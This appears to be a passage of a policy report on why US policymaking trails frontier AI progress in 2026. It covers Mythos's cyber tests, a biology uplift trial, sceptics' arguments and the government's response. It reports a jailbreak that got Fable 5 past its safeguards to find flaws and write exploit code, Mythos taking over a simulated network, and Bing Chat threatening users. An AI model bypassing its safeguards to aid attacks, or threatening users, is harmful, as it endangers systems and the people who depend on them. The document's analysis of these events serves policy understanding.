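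Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but the forecasts they cite use yet another standard. One is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI. The other is a model from the AI Futures Project, which studies how soon AI could transform the world. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version of that model predicted when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading laboratory would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI system could meet that standard and still be very poor at diplomacy.

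Estimates of when AI will gain a particular ability are more useful for planning than estimates of when AGI will arrive. One of IST's respondents said that AI can improve national security capabilities whatever anyone believes about AGI. An agency worried about attacks on power stations needs to know when AI could help a small group carry one out, which may be long before a panel of experts agrees that AGI exists.

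### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a more limited account. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on highly secure government systems, and that it identified some vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos was able to exploit them in that time.

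Finding a vulnerability, a flaw that might let an attacker in, is very different from breaking into a system. To break in, the attacker has to write code that exploits the flaw, run it on the target system, get past any other defences and reach something worth having. Some flaws are unusable because another safeguard prevents an attacker from exploiting them. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the internet, so an outsider would first have to find a way to reach them.

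The claim grew even stronger as it spread. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but social media users presented his words as confirmation that the NSA had been breached. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He inferred that the result depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, but the NSA has not published its findings.

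The official's version is also uncertain. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that it comes from a single anonymous source. The official's version also leaves open whether the testers later exploited the flaws, by hand or with the model's help. Warner may have accurately repeated what Rudd told him, and Rudd may have known more than the official was willing to tell a reporter. The public evidence supports only the claim that Mythos quickly found flaws in some very well-protected systems.

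That is impressive enough to justify urgent repairs. But a government that believed Warner's version would have to assume that any adversary with a similar model could already read its secrets, and it might start replacing whole networks. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, and the case for testing does not depend on his stronger claim.

Others thought the government was exaggerating how special Mythos was. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the restrictions it had placed on Anthropic's newest models in June. Their letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories wanted access to the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. But many of them regularly used other models, including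 open-source ones, for the same kind of work. If they were right about Mythos, restricting a single product would not have kept the capability from attackers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Claims about AI and biological weapons often rest on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) instead reports a randomised trial of real laboratory work, done in the summer of 2025 by 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use large language models and the other had only the internet. The tasks together represented the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

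Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

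The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, since more than nine in ten failed with or without AI. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Because so few novices succeeded, the rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates is wide, from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

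The result also shows why written tests can mislead. In UK AISI's uplift study, a frontier model greatly improved non-experts' written protocols for recovering a virus. But someone following a feasible protocol still has to keep the cells alive, avoid contamination and notice when a step has gone wrong. Many of the specialists in IST's survey likewise considered designing pathogens with AI much easier than growing, storing and spreading them.

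The trial cannot show how much a model from late 2026 would help. Time horizons on software tasks have grown several times over since the summer of 2025, but help with laboratory work may not have grown at the same rate. Better models may spot mistakes from a photograph or give clearer advice when an experiment fails, but they cannot do the pipetting. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked and might benefit more from advice on what to try next. An official who cites the trial as proof that AI poses no biological risk is relying on results from old models and the least skilled users.

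### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think that policymakers are more likely to overrate AI than to underrate it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI models, developing useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Even after electric motors were good enough, factories took decades to reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that test scores show how useful a model is, because a model that passes a law exam cannot necessarily do a lawyer's job.

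Marcus and Naam object that METR's chart sets a low bar for success and that models do much worse on companies' real research work. Both objections are good reasons not to treat the time horizon as a general measure of what AI can do at work.

Many practitioners in IST's survey would agree with the sceptics about adoption. When asked what would hold back the US military's use of AI, they often mentioned data that sits in separate systems and cannot be combined, and slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on constraints. One respondent complained that AI companies promise everything but their models fail drastically in national security settings. A ministry deciding how many staff an AI system will replace next year would probably get better advice from the sceptics than from the laboratories.

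It is less helpful to a ministry that is assessing threats. Reliability matters a great deal when every step has to work. If an AI logistics system performs twenty steps in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of completing all twenty correctly is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

An attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a given system, and twenty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

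1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Real attempts are not independent, because METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, and a failed attack may alert the defenders. But a criminal group can use a model that no hospital would trust. It also has no procurement rules, so it may not face the long delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in careful organisations.

The sceptics' strongest evidence therefore concerns how soon AI will change ordinary work. Their case is weaker if they conclude that models are not improving quickly. Naam's criticism is compatible with rapid improvement, since a model's time horizon on real research tasks can be short and still double every few months.

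### Was GPT-5 a plateau?

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many users, and critics took it as a sign that progress was slowing. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong. He said the leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance but were still improving strongly.

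The measurements show no plateau. METR's time horizon doubled about every four months between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about four times as long as GPT-5's, and even the low end of METR's very wide interval for Opus 4.6 is well above GPT-5's figure. Epoch AI's index, which covers a broader range of tests, also rose at a steady rate before and after GPT-5's launch. People who were disappointed by GPT-5 were often comparing it with the publicity, or with other models only a few months old.

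Sacks was right that no single company had pulled far ahead, and different companies have continued to take the lead since. When he posted in August 2025, public evidence also did not show AI accelerating its own development, but that part of his judgement has become outdated more quickly. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025.

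## Why does policy debate fall behind the research?

Policy debate falls behind AI research mainly because companies replace their models faster than researchers can study them, most of the people who understand the models work for those companies, and legislatures move slowly even when they accept the evidence. Secrecy, elections and competition with China add to the delay. The causes overlap, and it is hard to say how many months each contributes.

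### Evidence goes out of date

The 2025 biology trial shows how long it can take to produce good evidence. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and one of the authors wrote for METR that it took four people's full attention for more than a year. Hong and colleagues give the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins with the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
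| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which participants can use for the last 12 of 39 sessions |
| 18 August 2025 | Participants get access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five sessions |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends |
| 18 February 2026 | The researchers publish the results |

The trial's results were 180 days old when they came out. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since GPT-4 lost the top place on Epoch AI's index, models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change three or four times in 180 days. An official who cited the trial in late November 2026 was relying on results from models at least fifteen months old.

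Researchers can run a standard set of test questions much faster than the biology trial, but models eventually solve nearly all the questions. The best models reached that point on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, 14 months after its launch. Researchers could compare eight or nine successive leading models in that time, whereas the biology trial describes roughly one generation of models. But a test score is a poorer guide than the trial to what people can do with a model in a laboratory.

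Governments often rely on research summaries, which are older still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was written for governments by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Published in February, it says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, the best public models had an 80% time horizon about three times as long, and the best internal models were further ahead. The comparison is rough because "reliably" may not mean 80% in the report. Even so, one of the most authoritative summaries available to ministers was probably out of date within weeks.

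The trial's co-author proposes running such trials about every six months. If each still took six months to publish, the latest results would always be between six and twelve months old. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the leading written tests in biology. The co-author considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

This delay belongs mostly to the understanding lag. Outsiders can already use the models, but officials have no results to read.

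### Expertise inside the companies

To judge a claim about a new model, an official usually needs help from someone who has built or tested similar ones. Many of these people work for AI companies or have recently left them, so officials get much of their information from the firms they would regulate.

Universities are only partly independent of these firms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research finding that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. It also criticises an article in which seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal AI policies. Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. Those ties do not make the argument wrong, but a legislator who read the article would not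 have known to consider them.

The US government has some expertise of its own, chiefly in the Commerce Department's testing unit, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the government has renamed the unit twice and recently changed its leadership and staff. The law firm expects Congress to ask how this has affected the unit's capacity and independence. A House bill, which calls the unit CAISI, would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

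In November 2026, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus will ask its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence what happened. This should be quick, but the best-informed contact may work for the company responsible.

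A shortage of independent experts lengthens the understanding lag because officials cannot easily check what companies tell them. It also lengthens the response lag when an agency has too few specialists to write or enforce a rule.

### Secrecy

Commercial secrecy is the main cause of the access lag. Casper and colleagues describe how developers published the code and methods behind most leading AI systems until about 2020, but have since become much more selective. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

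Some secrecy is justified, for instance when a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But a company can give the same kind of reason for withholding a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

Classification causes a delay inside government. Once an intelligence agency has tested a model, only people with the right clearance can read the results, so some officials may understand a capability months before others. Most of Congress, for example, heard about the NSA's tests of Mythos from Senator Warner's remark and an anonymous official's correction. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that in September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI testing for all senators, many of whom had presumably not had one.

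Even a senator who has had such a briefing cannot tell voters what was in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety so that the public can see the work. The public could then follow more of the argument, but details of how to attack a particular system would still have to stay secret.

### The products officials use themselves

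Officials may also judge AI by the chatbots they have tried, which are often old or free versions. This is plausible but still a conjecture. Testing it would require a survey asking officials which models they use and what they believe the best ones can do.

Policymakers may underestimate AI because its abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image. An official who has watched a chatbot miscount may find it hard to believe that a similar model can find flaws in an operating system. People may also not use many of a model's abilities. In one biology trial, 40% of participants with AI never gave it a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped it find the mistake.

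Personal experience can also correct an overestimate. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The users were more accurate, because AI had no significant effect on how many people completed the whole workflow. If officials react the same way, those who never use AI may be the most likely to overrate it. For officials who use old products, the effect of experience would be part of the understanding lag, and a demonstration of a current model might shorten that lag considerably.

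### Visible harms

Legislators hear most about harms that their constituents can see. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in business. According to the Associated Press, members asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and energy use. Others worried about military AI that might refuse, on moral grounds, to fire, or the government's use of AI in the war with Iran. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

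The less visible dangers still got some attention. Many members were worried about Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and Representative Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the race to develop AI might lead to "our own destruction". But a single session on so many subjects could not examine any of them in depth.

Data centres provide stronger evidence, because people notice their electricity bills and new buildings near their homes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November, a Senate bill from September won a procedural vote by 73 to 25. It would protect electricity customers from data-centre costs. The main House bill on frontier AI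 safety, from June, had not passed by late November. The comparison is imperfect, because the Senate bill would also change federal permits for construction, and that change has its own supporters.

Casper and colleagues argue that research is similarly biased toward harms that have already happened, because they are easier to measure. They compare this with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings about a failure that had not yet occurred.

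Visible harms mainly delay legislators' response to the evidence about frontier models, because even those who accept it hear more often from voters about other problems.

### Legislative time

When Congress returned on 14 September 2026, the House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign. Amodei had called for slower AI development two days earlier, and OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said passing one "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

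Several committees share responsibility for AI because it affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. A special committee might coordinate their work, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

The House bill on frontier AI safety shows what the delay can mean. Its co-author Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, hopes that the House will pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, about seven months after he introduced it. Over seven months the time horizon grows by a factor of

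2^(7/7) = 2 at a seven-month doubling time, and 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 at four months.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by then, and members will have to start again. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that even with Democratic majorities, many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. President Trump can veto them, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

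These are all parts of the response lag, but the congressional calendar accounts for only some of it. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI in September, but House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency action. Congress could have set aside more than four days if its leaders had agreed on how to use them.

### Warnings from interested companies

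AI companies often know about a danger first, but they also benefit from publicity about how powerful their models are. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the former White House adviser David Sacks said people had to ask whether the company's warnings were real or a tactic, "part of their Chicken Little routine". According to Newsmax, he concluded that this one was "more on the real side", because models that get better at writing code should also get better at finding flaws in it.

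Some discount is reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Once the company issues a warning, the chance becomes

P = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

where *a* is the chance that the company would issue the warning if the model were dangerous, and *b* the chance that it would do so if the model were not. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 60%, the official's estimate rises only to 27%. If an independent tester with the same *a* but a *b* of 10% gives the warning, it rises to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show how an official can reason sensibly and still do very little about a true warning.

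Under the formula, a warning from a company with a stake in raising alarm may be no evidence of danger, but it is evidence of safety only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September Trump called the issue a "hoax". Showing that AI companies profit from alarm would not be enough to prove that it is one.

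Cautious officials who discount a company's warnings about its own model take longer to understand the danger, because they wait for someone without a commercial interest to confirm it. For Mythos the wait was short, because UK AISI tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones within days of the announcement. If a company does not allow outside testing, officials may have to wait for the model's release or for an accident.

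### The contest with China

Trump and Johnson both describe AI as a race that the United States could lose to China. On this view, a rule that slows American companies is a security risk regardless of the evidence about their models. Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its advantage.

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. If the government required a one-month review before every release, the average lead would fall to about six months and stay there, because companies could continue training new models during each review. A lasting slowdown in development would shrink the lead much more. If American progress fell to half its present speed and Chinese progress did not change, China would catch up in fourteen months. Chinese progress might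 slow as well if, as American laboratories allege, Chinese developers rely on distillation of American models.

Johnson's argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against testing or incident reports. Competition with China can also be a reason to act. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the United States could lose its advantage if Congress ignored national security concerns. By November, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

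Competition with China mostly affects the response lag. It makes Congress slower to adopt rules that bind American companies, but probably quicker to adopt rules aimed at China.

### Older theories of the problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

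The *pacing problem*, a term used by legal scholars such as Gary Marchant, is that technology changes faster than laws and institutions. It would exist even if everyone knew exactly what a technology could do, because Congress would still need time to agree on a bill. Collingridge's dilemma leaves members not knowing what to put in the bill, which passing laws faster would not solve. His dilemma helps to explain the access and understanding lags, while the pacing problem is mainly about the response lag.

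Frontier AI makes both parts of Collingridge's dilemma worse. He assumed that people learn about a technology as its use spreads, but companies may use their best models internally for months before the public can learn anything from them. And once a company has published an open-weight model, no government can withdraw it at any price.

The International AI Safety Reports use the term *evidence dilemma* for the choice governments face as a result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an early version. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden improvement in AI may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies this to loss of control over AI, warning that if progress is extremely fast and models commonly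 hide their real aims, waiting for clear proof may not leave enough time to prepare.

### When waiting is prudent

Some delay may be wise, because an early rule can target the wrong problem. The biology trial supports this. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Experts and superforecasters then predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the trial's core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5% with AI and 7% without. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. A law passed in spring 2025 based on written tests would probably have relied on an exaggerated view of what novices could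 do.

Rules can also go out of date when the technology changes. A law that defined dangerous models by the computing power used in their initial training would have become less accurate as companies made more of their improvements later in development.

In 2024 several members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument against SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed. They objected that the bill dealt with future harms for which there was little evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting helps only if someone is collecting the evidence, and that companies often have little reason to do so. Requiring companies to report incidents or disclose test results would produce some of that evidence, so it makes little sense to postpone such a rule until the evidence exists.

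Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that the sceptics are wrong about AI. When the tobacco industry's defenders were asking for more evidence in 1965, there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. The evidence for the most serious AI risks is much weaker.

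The trial's co-author suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a decision can be reversed. If a company finds a danger after releasing a model it still controls, it can strengthen the safeguards, so waiting a few months for a trial may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime. It cannot rely on this for an open-weight model, because it no longer controls the released copies. Safeguards may also take months to develop, so a company cannot wait for the trial's results before starting work on them.

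Waiting for better evidence makes sense for rules that would be hard to undo and that depend on a guess about one particular danger, but it makes little sense for reporting duties, which Congress could repeal if they proved useless. Caution about evidence also explains little of what happened in 2026 to the House bill on frontier AI safety, which would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws for three years, which lost it support among Democrats and safety advocates. A better study of what AI can do would not have settled that dispute.

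## What happened when Claude Mythos Preview reached Washington?

Some US officials knew about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. The government still took eight weeks to agree on a policy, and its main civilian cyber defence agency had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement. In June a government order led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for 18 days over a finding that the company considered minor. Mythos surprised many officials in April, but the June dispute was mostly between people who had seen much the same evidence.

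| Date (2026) | Event | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | The existence of Mythos leaks | −12 |
| 29 March | Axios reports private warnings to senior officials | −9 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 17 April | The White House chief of staff meets Anthropic's chief executive | 10 |
| 21 April | CISA still has no access | 14 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
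| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 63 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both | 66 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | 84 |
| 7 July | Press reports say CISA is using Mythos | 91 |

### The announcement and the British test

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave examples of flaws that Mythos had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

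Anthropic did not plan a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. Besides its launch partners, it gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in free use. It expected others to have similar capabilities soon, perhaps including people who would not use them safely.

Within days there was independent evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

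On short, isolated tasks, Mythos was only about level with other frontier models, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out. The two results are compatible, because small differences add up over a long attack. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish the attack in

0.963^32 ≈ 30%

of attempts. One that got each step right 93% of the time would finish in only

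0.93^32 ≈ 10%.

An official who saw only the results for single tasks could easily have missed the difference.

The simulated network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six in the first simulation could be chance.

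Earlier measurements had pointed in this direction. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Over the five months to April, these rates imply growth of

2^(5/8) ≈ 1.5 times and 2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1 times.

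Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. A well-informed official could have known in February that models were quickly getting better at hacking and started planning for one that would complete a whole attack alone. It was harder to foresee that this would happen by April.

### Who knew before April

According to NCT, an online news site, Axios reported on 29 March, three days after the leak, that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. This second-hand account is the earliest evidence of a warning, and it is not clear whether the warnings had begun earlier.

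Anthropic said on 7 April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model. A company official told Axios that the discussions included CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the government's AI testing unit. Çelebi (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also confirmed in April that the company had briefed the administration.

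A few officials had heard about Mythos from Anthropic at least nine days before the announcement, which shortened the access lag for them. But a briefing does not let an agency check the company's claims or use the model to scan its own networks. By 21 April, the Commerce Department's testers reportedly had the model and the NSA was using it, while CISA had only been briefed.

### The first weeks

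Vice President JD Vance had a White House briefing on AI's new capabilities, then held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Gokmen (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says Vance was alarmed that models like Mythos could enable attacks that local governments were not prepared for. The White House put the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response. Officials also asked Anthropic to pause wider access for operators of critical digital infrastructure.

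That request shows how hard the choice was. Every new user makes a leak or theft more likely, but an operator without the model cannot use it to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. Anthropic eventually widened access on 2 June, from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

Banks got an early warning. Field (2026) writes that the announcement reportedly led to emergency meetings between bank leaders and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell. Banks already had regulators who could call them together at short notice, whereas water utilities and local governments would normally look to CISA. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's staff and budget, and that its nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate approval.

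On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House called the meeting productive. When reporters asked Trump about it that day, he said he had no idea it had taken place, according to Newsmax.

### Why agencies could not get the model

Much of the difficulty came from a dispute that predated Mythos. In February Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that kept its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge blocked Trump's instruction in March, but Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while the case went on.

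Agencies that wanted Mythos therefore did not know whether they could have it. When they asked the White House budget office, it said it was looking into the matter. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. Another accused the company of "fear tactics" but accepted that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

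Oddly, the NSA was using Mythos although its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that CISA, which helps to protect power plants and banks, was not among the organisations with access. Technology leaders at the agencies still had no clear direction on how to get or use the model as of 10 June, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

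CISA had Mythos by 7 July at the latest, up to three months after the announcement. *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, says the agency was searching government software for flaws, though Reuters could not establish how much code it had checked or how serious the flaws were. CISA had known about Mythos since the announcement, so nearly all of that delay was response lag.

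### From ninety days to thirty

By early May the White House was considering an executive order on oversight of the most advanced models. Under the draft, the government would ask companies for access to a model up to 90 days before it went to other trusted partners. Trump was due to sign the order on a Thursday in May but cancelled, saying he worried it would be too burdensome. The blogger thezvi writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that for several days David Sacks and Elon Musk seemed to have persuaded him to drop it.

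Trump signed the order on 2 June after all. The text had barely changed, except that 90 days had become 30. A legal analysis on Mondaq calls this a compromise between officials worried about national security and others who opposed regulation. Taking part is voluntary, and the order's section on model reviews explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence.

The length of the review mattered to companies because a model typically leads Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. Under a 90-day review, a rival might have surpassed the world's best model before its developer could release it. A 30-day review avoids most of that risk but gives testers less time.

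Dean Ball, a policy analyst, asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. He also objected that the threshold for review would be classified, so laboratory staff without a clearance would not know whether the model they were training met it. Neil Chilson, another analyst, noted that the government had no deadline for deciding whether a model was subject to review, so the delay could be longer than 30 days.

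These people disagreed about how serious the downsides of reviews would be and how far to trust the government with them. None of them needed better information about Mythos to reach their views.

The order dealt with some of April's problems. It gave CISA 30 days to issue instructions for strengthening civilian government systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But agencies had 60 days to design the review process, so it might not exist until 1 August, 116 days after the Mythos announcement. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would nearly double in those 116 days.

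### The June directive

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it.

The government knew about the release in advance, but accounts of its response differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given notice several times and officials had not objected. The Miami Herald relays an account in which the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. Anthropic says officials had helped test the safeguards for weeks.

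On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down but did not explain the threat.

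In a formal order that came at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. In his letter, he cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

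The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Commerce relied on an unusual legal basis, its power to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to the Harvard Law Review, lawyers had not settled whether answering a foreigner's question with an AI model counts as an export. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

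### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three of them, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

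Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

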